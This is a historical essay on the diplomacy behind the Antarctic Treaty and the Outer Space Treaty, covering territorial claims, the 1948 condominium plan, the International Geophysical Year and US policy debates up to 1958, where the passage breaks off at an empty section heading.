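# How the Cold War Rivals Agreed Rules for Antarctica and Outer Space, and Whether AI Could Follow

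## Antarctica, outer space and the superpowers before the treaties

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 set aside territorial rivalry and limit weapons in two regions without inhabitants. The United States and the Soviet Union joined both while they opposed each other almost everywhere else. People who want the leading states to agree on rules for artificial intelligence now cite the two treaties as precedents. An earlier American plan for Antarctica, from 1948, would have excluded the Soviet Union, and it failed.

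### Seven claims and an empty sector

A territorial *claim* is a state's formal declaration that an area is under its sovereignty. Norway, for example, declared in January 1939 that Queen Maud Land was Norwegian. Seven states made such claims in Antarctica between 1908 and the early 1940s, most of them wedges that narrow to a point at the South Pole. Statoids' *Claims of Antarctica* gives the longitudes, here in order going east:

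| Claimant | Sector | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150° W to 90° W | |
| Chile | 90° W to 53° W | United Kingdom, Argentina |
| United Kingdom | 80° W to 20° W | Chile, Argentina |
| Argentina | 74° W to 25° W | United Kingdom, Chile |
| Norway | 20° W to 45° E | |
| Australia | 45° E to 136° E and 142° E to 160° E | |
| France | 136° E to 142° E | |
| New Zealand | 160° E to 150° W | |

Australia's claim is the largest, at 42 per cent of the continent by Geographical's figures. The dispute was over the three claims that overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends towards South America. According to the Norwegian Polar Institute's *Did you know that seven countries have claims in Antarctica?* (2011), Australia, France, New Zealand, Norway and Britain recognized one another's claims. Argentina and Chile were not part of this mutual recognition.

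Neither superpower claimed territory in Antarctica or recognized other countries' claims there. Reynolds (1963), in *History of United States Policy in Antarctica*, a talk from inside the State Department, traced the American position to a 1924 statement by Charles Evans Hughes, then Secretary of State. Hughes held that discovery, even with a ceremony of taking possession, gives no valid title unless people then settle the land. The United States therefore rejected the claims of others and made none, but reserved its rights. By Hughes's test, the Antarctic flights of the American explorers Richard Byrd and Lincoln Ellsworth gave the United States no title either, but officials still treated them as a basis of claim, meaning grounds for making a claim later. The Soviet Union had a possible basis in the voyage of Fabian von Bellingshausen, who sailed round the continent for Russia in 1819–21.

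American files from 1948 suggest that the land was worth little. Forrestal (1948), in *The Secretary of Defense (Forrestal) to the Secretary of State*, reported the Joint Chiefs' opinion that Antarctica had "little apparent strategic value to the United States now". Their main worry was the sea route round Cape Horn, which would become the shortest way between the American coasts if the Panama Canal closed. The State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Policy Planning Staff* (1948) said that Antarctica's economic value lay chiefly in whales, which factory ships could process without a base on land. It called Britain's quarrel with Argentina and Chile "almost entirely a matter of prestige".

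Prestige was reason enough for governments to send warships to Antarctica, and the dispute later led to gunfire. Britain sent two naval vessels south in 1948, after Argentina and Chile had refused to take the dispute to the International Court. According to Reynolds, an Argentine party fired a machine gun over the heads of a British landing party in 1952 and forced it back to its ship. Early the next year the British tore down an Argentine hut and a Chilean hut on Deception Island. The three governments had shown a little restraint in January 1949, when they told each other that they foresaw no need to send warships south of latitude 60° that season, apart from routine movements. *Territorial Claims in the Antarctic* (1949) includes the British Foreign Office's announcement. The understanding covered only ships, however, and the later incidents were about bases.

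### The eight-power plan of 1948

A *regime* is the set of rules, decision procedures and bodies by which states govern one subject or area. Whaling already had one, under a 1946 convention that set catch rules and created a commission to revise them. In June 1948 American planners drafted a regime for Antarctica. They first proposed a United Nations trusteeship, which the seven claimants and the United States would administer jointly. Britain objected that the UN link would give Moscow an opening to interfere, and the draft sent to the claimants on 9 August instead proposed a condominium, in which the eight states would share sovereignty.

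The states would merge their claims and promise not to seek a division of the territory. A commission with one member from each state would govern the area. It would decide substantive matters by a two-thirds majority, and the members would split its costs equally. Expeditions would have free access under the commission's rules. The United States had no claim to merge, so it planned to announce one once the others had agreed to negotiate, then suspend it when the regime began.

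That American claim had a second purpose. Requiring a claim for a seat would exclude the Soviet Union unless it made one, whereas exploration alone would have let it ask for a seat. The planners also wanted any clause on later members worded to "exclude the possibility of admitting the Soviet Union", according to the State Department paper. In public the department spoke of science. *Eight Power Control Of Antarctica Proposed By America*, a newspaper report from that August, described its wish to promote "scientific investigation and research". The policy also kept out friendly states. When South Africa asked to take part, an American official replied that an early invitation might set a precedent for others, and that he had Russia in mind.

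Forrestal had seen a flaw in this plan before it went out. States that pooled their claims would tacitly accept each claim as valid, though no court had tested it. If Moscow then claimed Peter I Island and Alexander I Land, both discovered by Bellingshausen, the eight states would have little ground for refusing. He preferred to press American claims and send the whole question to a court.

Forrestal also opposed *demilitarization*, a ban on military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests in an area. An early working draft included an optional article under which the parties would build no "military establishments or fortifications" in Antarctica. Forrestal wanted the article removed, and the August draft instead let the eight take "all necessary measures" for peace and security. In 1948, then, the American military wanted to keep Antarctica open to its own forces and exclude the Soviet Union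 from participating. In 1959 the United States signed a treaty that demilitarized the continent and included the Soviet Union as a party.

Most claimants had a simpler reason to dislike the plan. Each would have exchanged exclusive title to a territory for one vote in eight. Britain accepted in principle. Douglas (1948), in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*, reported that Australia and New Zealand agreed to the British acceptance. However, Secretary of State George Marshall (1948), in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State*, recorded that the Australian ambassador had earlier told him Australia had never thought an international administration necessary. France was willing to talk but reluctant to renounce anything.

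Norway refused, and its note contained the sharpest criticism of the plan. To suit Britain, the Americans had left out the South Shetland and South Orkney islands, which were among the places that Britain, Argentina and Chile were quarrelling over. Norway would have given up land that none of the other claimants wanted, and the dispute would have continued.

Argentina rejected the plan even as a basis for discussion. Pascual La Rosa, an undersecretary in its foreign ministry, told the visiting American envoy, Caspar Green, that agreement on Antarctica would be easy if Washington stopped backing Britain's hold on the Falkland Islands. Making agreement on one issue depend on concessions on another is called *linkage*.

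### Chile's standstill

Chile also said no, but it made a counterproposal. In July 1948 Julio Escudero Guzmán, a former legal adviser to the Chilean foreign ministry, handed Green a draft declaration that would freeze all existing legal rights and interests in Antarctica for five or ten years. Nothing a signatory did there during that time would legally affect its rights. Chile's formal reply in October added an exchange of scientific data. Bowers (1948), in *The Ambassador in Chile (Bowers) to the Secretary of State*, also reported that the foreign minister had explained that no Chilean government could abandon the claims "without serious collision with public opinion".

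The Escudero plan avoided that difficulty because no country had to give up its claim. It also removed the reason for building huts, since a hut built by a country during the freeze would not strengthen that country's claim.

That November Chile pressed for a standstill on new posts. The Foreign Office told Douglas it was completely unwilling, because agreement might look like recognition that the existing Argentine and Chilean posts were legal. A freeze preserves whatever exists on the day it starts, so a government that thinks itself wronged on that day has good reason to refuse. The wording of any freeze therefore had to leave the status of existing posts open, a problem that the drafters of the 1959 treaty took up again.

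The Americans were worried instead about the Soviet Union. When Chile's ambassador raised the plan with Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett in August 1948, Lovett warned that time was short because one person in the world could upset any agreement if he so decided. The ambassador thought he meant Great Britain, and Lovett had to explain that he meant the Soviet Union.

Washington eventually accepted a standstill on territorial claims. *Tethered to an iceberg* (1999), a history of American policy in these years, notes that this change made it harder to see how to exclude the Soviet Union, probably because a condominium needed members with territory to contribute, whereas a standstill could include any state with a reserved right. Reynolds recalled that American officials considered the Chilean text through 1955 and revised it "many, many times", without result.

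### Moscow's answer in 1950

In February 1949, a general meeting of the Soviet Geographical Society passed a resolution on the importance of the Russian discoveries in Antarctica. *Russia and Antarctica* (Kirwan, 1950) describes the resulting appeal to the Soviet government not to let the American scheme be discussed without Russian participation. The government made the same argument on 7 June 1950 in a memorandum to the United States and six of the claimants. It did not send the memorandum to Chile, which had broken off relations with Moscow.

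In the memorandum, the Soviet government refused to "recognize as legal" any Antarctic regime that other states decided on without it. It based this refusal on Bellingshausen's voyage, Soviet whaling in Antarctic waters, and the value of weather observations there to the northern hemisphere. It made no territorial claim, and it offered to examine any proposal on procedure or on the regime itself. The full text is in *The Soviet Memorandum on the Antarctic, 1950* (1950).

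Western officials were in no hurry to reply to Moscow. In July 1950, Hulley told a British diplomat that the Korean War was one more reason to wait and that perhaps no answer was necessary (Hulley 1950, *Memorandum of Conversation*). He also advised against telling the Soviets how weak their legal case was, since that might provoke them into sending expeditions. Soviet expeditions came anyway, under the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme of 1957–58. In *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica*, CIA analysts expected the Soviets to stay on afterwards and to avoid a specific claim, "preferring the freedom resulting from a reservation of all rights". This was also the American position. As late as 1957, the State Department was sending the National Security Council studies of the earlier plans for a condominium and a trusteeship, which Boggs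 circulated (Boggs 1957, *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat (Boggs)*).

### Space before and after Sputnik

There were no territorial claims to settle in space, and there was hardly any law. The Chicago Convention of 1944 recognises a state's sovereignty over the airspace above its territory but sets no upper limit on that airspace, and no treaty covered what lay beyond it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It crossed many countries without permission, and no government protested. After that, any government would have found it hard to argue that sovereignty extends upwards without limit.

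The first space rockets came out of weapons programmes. The R-7, which launched Sputnik, had made its first successful flight as an intercontinental missile about six weeks earlier. The first American satellite, Explorer 1, went up in January 1958 on a rocket developed from the army's Redstone missile. Banning the rockets would have ended spaceflight along with the missiles, so negotiators who wanted to preserve spaceflight had to look for limits on what a rocket carried.

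People feared a nuclear bomb in orbit, which might come down almost anywhere with little warning. But it would pass near a given target only at certain times, and it would be harder to aim and keep under control than a missile on the ground. These drawbacks made a ban easier to accept, though checking compliance would still not be easy.

*Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Under the whaling convention, for instance, inspectors travelled on every factory ship, but this was a weak form of verification because each government appointed the inspectors for its own ships. A visitor could walk into an Antarctic station and look, but nobody on the ground in 1957 could look inside a satellite.

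The superpowers also had military uses for orbit that they wanted to keep. The United States was developing reconnaissance satellites before Sputnik flew. It therefore matters that *denuclearization*, a ban on nuclear weapons in an area, is different from demilitarization, because it may leave other military uses lawful. In the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, for example, Latin American states renounced nuclear weapons but kept their armies. Antarctica ended up with both kinds of ban, while orbital space got only a ban on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

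### Dates, 1948 to 1967

- **9 August 1948:** The United States sends the claimants its eight-power plan.
- **7 June 1950:** The Soviet Union declares that it will accept no Antarctic settlement made without it.
- **1 July 1957:** The International Geophysical Year begins.
- **4 October 1957:** The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 1.
- **2 May 1958:** The United States invites eleven governments, the Soviet one among them, to negotiate an Antarctic treaty.
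- **1 December 1959:** Twelve states sign the Antarctic Treaty in Washington.
- **12 December 1959:** The UN General Assembly sets up COPUOS, its Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, as a permanent body.
- **23 June 1961:** The Antarctic Treaty enters into force.
- **5 August 1963:** The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.
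- **17 October 1963:** The General Assembly calls on states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.
- **27 January 1967:** The Outer Space Treaty opens for signature in Washington, London and Moscow. It enters into force on 10 October.

The Antarctic Treaty reserves the area south of 60° South for peaceful purposes. It protects freedom of scientific research, bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, and grants a right of inspection. It leaves every state's legal position on territory unchanged and bars new or larger claims while it is in force.

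The Outer Space Treaty allows all states to explore and use space, but no state may acquire sovereignty over any part of it, including the Moon and other celestial bodies. The parties may not station weapons of mass destruction in space. They may use celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes, a limit that does not apply to orbital space.

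## Starting with science: the International Geophysical Year

The first Soviet stations in Antarctica and the first satellite in orbit were contributions to the International Geophysical Year (IGY). Scientists planned the programme, which governments funded and which ran from 1 July 1957 to 31 December 1958. Twelve countries did Antarctic research under it, and the same twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty eleven months after it ended.

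### Scientists organize a world programme

The American physicist Lloyd Berkner proposed the programme in 1950 to a small group at a colleague's house in Silver Spring, Maryland, according to *The Academy of Sciences Stakes a Claim*, a chapter of NASA history. He wanted to hold a third International Polar Year in 1957–58, when solar activity would be near its peak. In the first two, in 1882–83 and 1932–33, countries had coordinated their observations in the polar regions.

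The proposal then went through scientific associations rather than foreign ministries. Their umbrella body, the International Council of Scientific Unions, endorsed it in January 1951, according to *Editorial Note*, a summary by the State Department's historians. Other scientists objected to a purely polar programme, so the planners extended it to the whole earth and renamed it the International Geophysical Year. A special committee, known by its French initials as CSAGI, ran the programme. Its members represented scientific unions rather than countries. The British geophysicist Sydney Chapman was its president, and Berkner was his deputy.

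CSAGI chose the fields of study and coordinated the observations, and each country paid for its own part. In the United States, the National Academy of Sciences planned and ran the work (National Science Foundation, 1955). The twelve countries spent an estimated $280 million in Antarctica alone. Bulkeley (2008) found in *Aspects of the Soviet IGY* that directors of Soviet institutes had diverted IGY funds to other purposes, and that about 50 Soviet stations missed their deadline.

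Sources disagree on how many countries took part. Bulkeley counts 65 national committees, Hodder Education's *The Antarctic Treaty* gives 67 countries, and the UK Antarctic Heritage Trust's *What was the International Geophysical Year?* gives about 70. Bulkeley counts 2,456 stations worldwide, including 558 run by the United States, 223 by the Soviet Union and 129 by Britain. The number of bases on the Antarctic continent rose from 20 in 1955 to 48. Counts that include the surrounding islands and waters are higher. The Trust gives 50 stations, and Hirji (2015), in *Benchmarks*, gives more than 60.

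Observers sent their results to World Data Centers. The United States hosted Center A, the Soviet Union hosted Center B, and countries in Western Europe, Australia and Japan shared Center C. Every host agreed to exchange data freely. This was a change for the Soviet Union, which CIA analysts noted in January 1958 had shared only weather data from its earth science research before the IGY.

The Soviet Union had taken some time to join. Its Academy of Sciences did not belong to the international council, and Bulkeley dates the first verifiable invitation to September 1952. Soviet scientists had reason to be careful. In a 1949 purge of geologists, at least four had died under interrogation or later in the camps. Vladimir Belousov, who later helped lead the Soviet IGY, had lost his university lectureship for a time after citing foreign authorities as equals of Soviet ones. The academy accepted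 in March 1954, a year after Stalin's death. The invitation had come from scientists, but the change of regime in Moscow probably made it possible for the academy to accept.

### The gentlemen's agreement of 1955

In July 1955, delegates from eleven countries met in Paris to plan the Antarctic stations. The chairman, French colonel Georges Laclavère, announced at the start that the Soviet Union would send an expedition. The Soviet delegate, Belousov, arrived three days later and said that his country would build at the South Pole, where most of the territorial claims converge. The United States had already said it would build there, so Belousov immediately agreed to build instead at the point on the continent farthest from any sea.

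Argentina and Chile had come to Paris uneasy, because open access for researchers conflicted with exclusive ownership. Chile, the poorest of the countries working in Antarctica, also could not win a scientific competition with the others. The two delegations asked the meeting to declare that IGY research would have no bearing on sovereignty. Laclavère at first objected that even this motion would introduce politics. But the other Western delegations feared that the Soviet Union would use its stations to support a claim, and the motion offered them some protection. The result was the "gentlemen's agreement" that nothing done for the IGY would affect anyone's legal position.

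*Politics at the first Comité Special de l'Année Geophysique Internationale (CSAGI) Antarctic conference* (Bulkeley, 2009) describes how the conference unanimously passed a Chilean resolution declaring the meeting's purposes exclusively scientific. Bulkeley calls the resolution itself a political move, and delegates reported that political interventions kept disturbing the meeting.

The agreement mattered because states normally establish or strengthen title to land by acting as its owner, for instance by granting or refusing permission to visitors. A government weakens its title if it lets another state act as owner without objecting. The Soviet Union set up its Mirny station on the coast of the Australian sector in the 1955–56 season. Two years later it built Vostok and Sovetskaya far inland in the same sector.

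Without the Paris agreement, Australia would have had to either make a protest it could not enforce or stay silent about the Soviet stations and risk weakening its territorial claim. The Soviet Union could not have asked permission without recognizing that claim. Under the agreement, the Soviet Union did not need to ask, and Australia could leave the stations alone without harming its legal position.

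This was close to the standstill that Escudero had drafted for Chile in 1948. But the 1955 version came from a meeting of scientists, bound no government, and covered only the IGY.

Governments also did not act as if they fully trusted the agreement. Britain, Argentina and Chile built no bases outside the areas they claimed. Belgium and Japan built in the Norwegian sector with Norway's consent, as they would have done under the old rules. A Chilean diplomat wrote home from Paris that the great powers had found a formula, "acting in the name of science", for taking possession of Antarctica. The agreement dealt with legal title and not security, so it could not reassure Australian ministers, who worried that the Soviet bases could support missile or submarine attacks on Australia.

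### A satellite for science and a right of overflight

CSAGI met in Rome in the autumn of 1954 and called on governments to consider launching small satellites for the IGY. The United States also had a military interest in satellites. An internal history released by the NRO, the American agency for reconnaissance satellites, dates the country's first space programme to 1954, when the Air Force got permission to begin preliminary work on a reconnaissance satellite.

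Such a satellite had a legal problem, because nobody knew how far up Soviet airspace reached.

In May 1955 the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, considered a draft policy on satellites, NSC 5520. The draft included a scientific panel's advice to start a programme immediately to put a very small satellite in orbit, and to re-examine the law on "Freedom of Space" in the light of new weapons. NSC 5520 recommended launching a scientific satellite for the IGY and also developing reconnaissance satellites.

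The council approved the scientific satellite on 26 May. Two months later, the White House press secretary presented it as the American contribution to the IGY (Hagerty, 1955, *Statement by James C. Hagerty, The White House, July 29, 1955*). This description was true but incomplete.

A small scientific satellite, announced in advance and part of a programme that the Soviet Union had joined, would cross Soviet territory first. If Moscow did not object, that would set a precedent for the reconnaissance satellites to follow. The historian Walter McDougall argued in 1985, from the council's declassified papers, that setting this precedent was a hidden purpose of the IGY satellite. Later historians still disagree about how much it influenced the decision. Competition was clearly a motive too, since NSC 5520 also noted a Soviet commission on interplanetary communications, which Moscow had announced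 in April 1955.

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik 1, in the same week that CSAGI was holding a conference on rockets and satellites in Washington. The satellite was officially part of the Soviet IGY programme. Part of international law is custom, which grows out of what states do and what other states accept. A government's silence counts as acceptance only if it knows what is happening and has reason to object. Both conditions were met when governments stayed silent about Sputnik, since everyone knew about the satellite and it crossed the territory of states that guarded their airspace closely.

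The Soviet Union could hardly object afterwards to American satellites passing overhead, because its own satellite had already flown over other countries. When the National Security Council discussed the satellite's implications for American security that October, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, pointed out that the Soviets had helped by setting this precedent.

The precedent was narrower than Quarles might have liked. Governments had accepted a small radio transmitter launched in the name of science, but that did not mean they would accept a camera, and the Soviet Union contested spy satellites into the 1960s. Freedom of passage also did not settle whether countries could put weapons in orbit, since a bomb would follow the same kind of path as a scientific instrument.

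### Navies, spies and Beijing

Many IGY expeditions to Antarctica relied on the military because academies of sciences had no icebreaker fleets. The US Navy carried the American expeditions south under the name Operation Deep Freeze, and in 1956 Admiral George Dufek became the first person to stand at the South Pole since Scott's party in 1912. Chile put a general in charge of planning its IGY programme. The Antarctic Treaty later had to allow military support for science, since a strict ban on military personnel would have left many scientists without transport.

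Intelligence gathering was part of the plan from the beginning. When Berkner made his proposal in 1950, he was also writing a State Department report on science and foreign relations. Its secret annex included the argument that more international contact would offer better chances to gather intelligence. The CIA also watched the Soviet expeditions. Its analysts judged in a secret report, *Antarctic Exploration and Research by the Soviets*, that nine seasons of observations from whaling expeditions and long experience in the Arctic had greatly improved Soviet capabilities for the IGY.

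Governments also wanted to know what the land was worth. In January 1956 an American admiral advised the National Security Council to make no claims until the IGY revealed what resources Antarctica had. Geology and mapping were too sensitive for the joint programme, so countries did that work separately during the same period.

The IGY's clearest political failure concerned China. Belousov led a scientific delegation there in 1955, and that September Chapman announced that the academy in Beijing was joining, as he had always wanted. Beijing later withdrew in protest at Taiwan's participation. Scientists had found a way in Paris to work on land whose ownership was disputed, but they had no similar solution for two governments that each claimed to represent China.

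### Did the science cause the treaties?

Many accounts of the Antarctic Treaty treat it as a product of the IGY. The UK Antarctic Heritage Trust says the programme paved the way for the treaty, and quotes President Eisenhower as saying in 1957 that the IGY's most important result was to show that people of all nations could work together. Beck's *Fifty years on* reports that Vasili Kuznetsov, who led the Soviet delegation at the treaty conference, counted the cooperation in Antarctica among the "favourable conditions" for the conference's success. Kuznetsov also credited better relations between East and West, including Khrushchev's visit to the United States in September 1959.

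The case for starting with science rests on practical results as well as goodwill. By 1958 the countries involved were used to working together and had set up a committee to continue doing so. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Scientists and politicians fall into step*, the committee first met that year to draw up a research programme for the whole continent.

The IGY also provided a list of participants for the negotiations. In May 1958 Eisenhower invited eleven governments, all of which had sponsored Antarctic research under the programme, as Time's *The Antarctic Thaw over the Ice* reported the following year. With the United States, the group included both superpowers and all seven claimants. South Africa, which an American official had discouraged in 1948, now qualified largely through weather research on islands well north of the Antarctic.

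Choosing countries by whether they sponsored scientists could also keep others out. In secret talks early in 1958, the British diplomat Lord Hood observed that a test of "direct and substantial interest" would exclude "Soviet puppets and other undesirables". To meet such a test, a country would have to do research in Antarctica, which few could afford.

Critics of the scientific explanation make different arguments. Bulkeley, in *The political origins of the Antarctic Treaty* (2009), calls it a "creation myth" that flatters earth scientists. He grants that it contains an important truth, but thinks it gives too little credit to the many non-scientists who had advocated international control of Antarctica since 1910. Moore, in *Particular generalisation* (2008), stresses the influence of the movement against nuclear weapons and the strategic side of American policy, which he finds less enlightened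 than its reputation. Ryan Musto, another historian of the treaty, also puts strategy ahead of science.

Officials at the time could be just as blunt. Beck quotes the American official Henry Dater, who wrote in July 1959 that "science is the shield behind which these activities are carried out". Beck also cites John Heap, a long-serving British polar official, who thought "fear of chaos" over the claims had driven the negotiators.

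The dates support the critics. Chile had proposed a standstill in 1948, and the Soviet Union had demanded to be included in talks in 1950, so neither idea came out of the IGY. The United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand began secret talks on Antarctica's future in August 1957, the programme's second month. There had been little time for trust to grow by then, although the Soviet Union already had stations in Antarctica.

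The Arctic was also one of the IGY's special regions, and both superpowers did research there, yet they did not demilitarize it. Joint research by itself therefore cannot have been enough to demilitarize Antarctica.

The IGY made exclusive ownership of Antarctica harder to justify because nobody found minerals worth mining, and soundings showed that the ice was often kilometres thick. These results mattered in London, where a review of the colonies in May 1957 had estimated that defending the Antarctic claim cost £200,000 a year more than whaling taxes brought in. The review had postponed the question of strategic minerals until the IGY results were in. The results had less effect in Argentina and Chile, where governments valued the land as part of the nation whatever was under it.

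The IGY's largest effect was probably to bring the Soviet Union into Antarctica and give it a reason to stay. Howkins, in *Political Meteorology*, dates the peak of superpower rivalry there to the IGY itself, but argues that the programme opened a way to settle the question of sovereignty, at least in part. Gan, in *Will the Russians abandon Mirny to the penguins after 1959*, shows that the Soviet Union consistently supported proposals to continue the research, while other governments speculated about whether Soviet scientists would ever leave.

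Some of the Soviet reasons for staying longer were mundane. Bulkeley found that by the spring of 1958, leading figures in the Soviet programme wanted at least another year because stations that opened late had lost so much data that they could not otherwise justify the expense. Western governments still had to plan for Soviet bases that would outlast the IGY, and the gentlemen's agreement did not cover what happened afterwards.

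## Deciding to invite the rival to an Antarctic conference

On 26 June 1957, five days before the International Geophysical Year began, the National Security Council adopted a policy of claiming territory in Antarctica once the programme was over. The United States had still claimed nothing ten months later, when President Eisenhower invited the Soviet Union to a conference on the continent's future. By then American officials had considered claiming territory at once, governing Antarctica together with friendly states, placing it under the United Nations, and bringing the Soviet Union in.

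### The case for claiming first

American officials had considered claiming part of Antarctica before the Soviet Union built stations there. Dobransky's *The Eisenhower Administration's Formulation of U.S. Antarctic Policy, 1953-1959* traces the idea through the National Security Council's policy papers. In 1954 the council's planners recommended announcing a claim soon, but Eisenhower thought this premature and likely to create more problems than it solved. The paper he approved, NSC 5424/1, reserved American rights and aimed at an agreement among "free world" claimants. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, asked for clearer wording on keeping the Soviet Union out of any talks, and the council agreed.

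In September 1955 the council learned that a Soviet expedition was coming. Harold Stassen, the president's adviser on disarmament, wanted the United States to announce a claim before the expedition landed, because he thought the Soviets would never leave. NSC 5528, the planners' next paper, slightly favoured claiming only the sector that no other state had claimed. If the United States claimed land inside its allies' sectors, it would be in a weak position to object when the Soviet Union did the same. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, preferred at this stage to claim nothing. They feared that a claim to the empty sector alone would look like acceptance of everyone else's claims.

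Eisenhower doubted that the land was worth the expense. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), he said that before he bought a horse he wanted to know what he would do with it "besides feed him". He decided to keep reserving American rights, and told his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, to sound out friendly countries about a condominium (shared sovereignty).

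In March 1957 Australia reopened the question of an American claim by campaigning publicly for one. The State Department was sympathetic, for reasons given in a draft policy that Boggs circulated that May. A claim would put the United States in a better legal position to oppose Soviet claims and to back Australia. If the claim covered the unclaimed land, the United States and its allies would together have claimed the whole continent.

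But a claim would not make the Soviets leave, and it might provoke them to make their own. Dobransky reports that CIA officials thought the likely Soviet reaction would outweigh anything gained by "pleasing the Australians". The Interior Department and the National Science Foundation also opposed a claim at that time. Robert Cutler, who chaired the council's planning board, concluded that "the Soviets can be denied access to the Antarctic continent only by force".

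NSC 5715/1, the policy of June 1957, was a compromise on when the United States should make a claim. The May draft had proposed a target date of 1 January 1959, the day after the IGY ended, or earlier if Moscow made a claim first. Even the supporters of a claim did not want to spend much on it. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records Dulles insisting that the United States already had a good enough basis for its claims and did not need to pay for more science than it wanted.

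### A regime of friends, or the United Nations

The State Department had sent the planners two studies of international administration along with the May draft. The first returned to the eight-power condominium of 1948. Its attraction was legal, since the eight states could assert lawful control of Antarctica and question the Soviet right to be there. They would also no longer have to settle which of them owned what, and Washington could avoid defining the exact extent of its own claim.

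Most of the objections concerned the Soviet stations. Moscow would probably answer a condominium by claiming territory, and could then demand a share in the administration or run its own zone. The department's officials thought that even a Soviet military base in such a zone would be difficult to challenge legally. They also expected India and the Soviet Union to attack the plan as cover for a Western military base, and Argentina and Chile to refuse it as they had before.

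The other study considered a UN trusteeship, in which states administer a territory under UN supervision. Trusteeships were mainly meant to prepare colonies for self-government, but the UN Charter didn't rule out uninhabited land. The United States could avoid a Soviet veto by not labelling Antarctica a "strategic" area. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, had to approve the terms for strategic areas. Other trusteeships needed approval from two-thirds of the General Assembly, where no state had a veto.

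The Charter also required agreement among the "states directly concerned", a phrase that the UN had never defined. The State Department expected the Soviet Union to claim part of the unclaimed sector. Since none of the seven claimants had really occupied its sector, a Soviet claim would be about as good in law as theirs, and it would be hard to argue that the Soviet Union alone was not concerned. The UN could avoid this problem by administering Antarctica itself. The Soviet Union would then have no direct role, but neither would the United States or the claimants.

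In May 1957 the planners did not offer Soviet membership as an option. Their draft called the Soviet Union "unacceptable" as a trustee and made it an objective to "exclude our most probable enemies". The joint work on Chile's standstill plan had the same purpose. Moore points out in *Thirty-Seven Degrees Frigid* that all the governments concerned wanted to keep the Soviet Union out, but the International Geophysical Year made the Soviet presence legitimate before they had made much progress.

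### Soundings among allies, and the admirals' objections

In October 1957 American officials discussed the idea of an international regime in secret talks with Britain, Australia and New Zealand. On 10 January 1958 Paul Daniels, the ambassador who handled Antarctica for the State Department, described the talks to the Joint Chiefs. He said the regime would now include every nation with a "direct and substantial interest", and he counted the Soviet Union among them. He called it an open question whether the Soviets would be easier to control inside the regime or outside it.

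The allies disagreed about the Soviet Union. The Australian Department of External Affairs (1957) instructed its diplomats to oppose extending the IGY because more time would give the Soviets more opportunities to establish their interest. New Zealand said in January 1958 that the Soviets should be invited if a conference was to succeed. Britain was approaching other governments about its own proposal for an international authority, as the headings of a South African file in the Stellenbosch University archives show.

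The secret talks soon became known. On 18 February members of parliament questioned the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, about what he had discussed with Australia and New Zealand, and Hansard (1958) records one of them asking about "international control of Antarctica". This put Washington under some time pressure, because Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, had already warned that the Soviets would make their own claim once they learned of the talks.

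Burke was the main opponent of a regime that included the Soviet Union. His navy was spending heavily at McMurdo, which lies in the New Zealand sector, and he worried about "building a house on someone else's lot". The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records that he suggested the United States, Australia and New Zealand jointly assert sovereignty over everything they claimed.

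Two weeks later, on 24 January, the Chiefs' chairman, General Nathan Twining, said that the Chiefs were now ready to assert claims, reversing their 1955 advice. Burke wanted to claim every area to which the United States had any legitimate title. General Thomas White of the air force suggested applying the Monroe Doctrine, the old American warning to outside powers to keep out of the Western Hemisphere. Daniels replied that much of Antarctica is in the Eastern Hemisphere.

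Daniels also argued against making broad claims, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). He said they would cause quarrels with friendly countries, and that a claim made during the IGY would politicize it and might lead to a debate at the UN. He added that the Soviets would probably keep their bases whatever the United States did, and would work harder to strengthen their position if the other countries left them out.

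Burke objected that the United States kept its agreements and the Soviet Union did not. Daniels replied that an international regime would give them a better chance to see what the Soviets were doing. Burke saw Soviet membership as a weakness because he was comparing the regime with an agreement that everyone kept. Daniels was considering what would happen without any agreement, when the Soviet bases would still be there and nobody would have a right to inspect them.

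Daniels also argued that even if the conference failed, Washington would have restated its rights and would get credit for trying. This did not persuade the Chiefs, who told the meeting that they opposed internationalization.

### What the intelligence agencies expected

On 11 February 1958 the intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, SNIE 11-3-58, of how Moscow would react. The analysts expected the Soviet response to depend largely on whether the United States made a claim first.

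| If the United States ... | the Soviet Union would probably ... |
|---|---|
| claimed territory and then called a conference | stay away, and propose a much larger conference or a UN debate |
| called a conference without making a claim | attend |
| formed a regime without the Soviet Union | ignore it and continue its work |

The CIA and the other agencies reasoned that if the Soviet government came to a conference after an American claim, it would seem to be accepting that claim. It would be especially unlikely to come if the United States then proposed a freeze on new claims, because it would be giving up a right that the Americans had just used. If neither superpower had made a claim, a freeze would treat them alike. If the agencies were right, the United States could not make the claim Burke wanted and trade it away later, because the claim would probably have kept the Soviets from attending.

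The analysts also expected that Moscow, once there, would accept nothing less than equal status with the seven claimants. They expected it to resist majority voting, although it might give up a veto if the regime had no control over its actual operations. They thought Moscow would consider its other negotiations with the West when deciding, and might not want to seem unreasonable over Antarctica. They warned that it might call its own conference if it found out about the Western talks.

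The head of intelligence at the State Department warned in a footnote that if the West insisted on an exception to complete military neutralization, such as one for defensive weapons, the Soviet Union would probably refuse to join and might put military forces at its own stations.

### The council meeting of 6 March 1958

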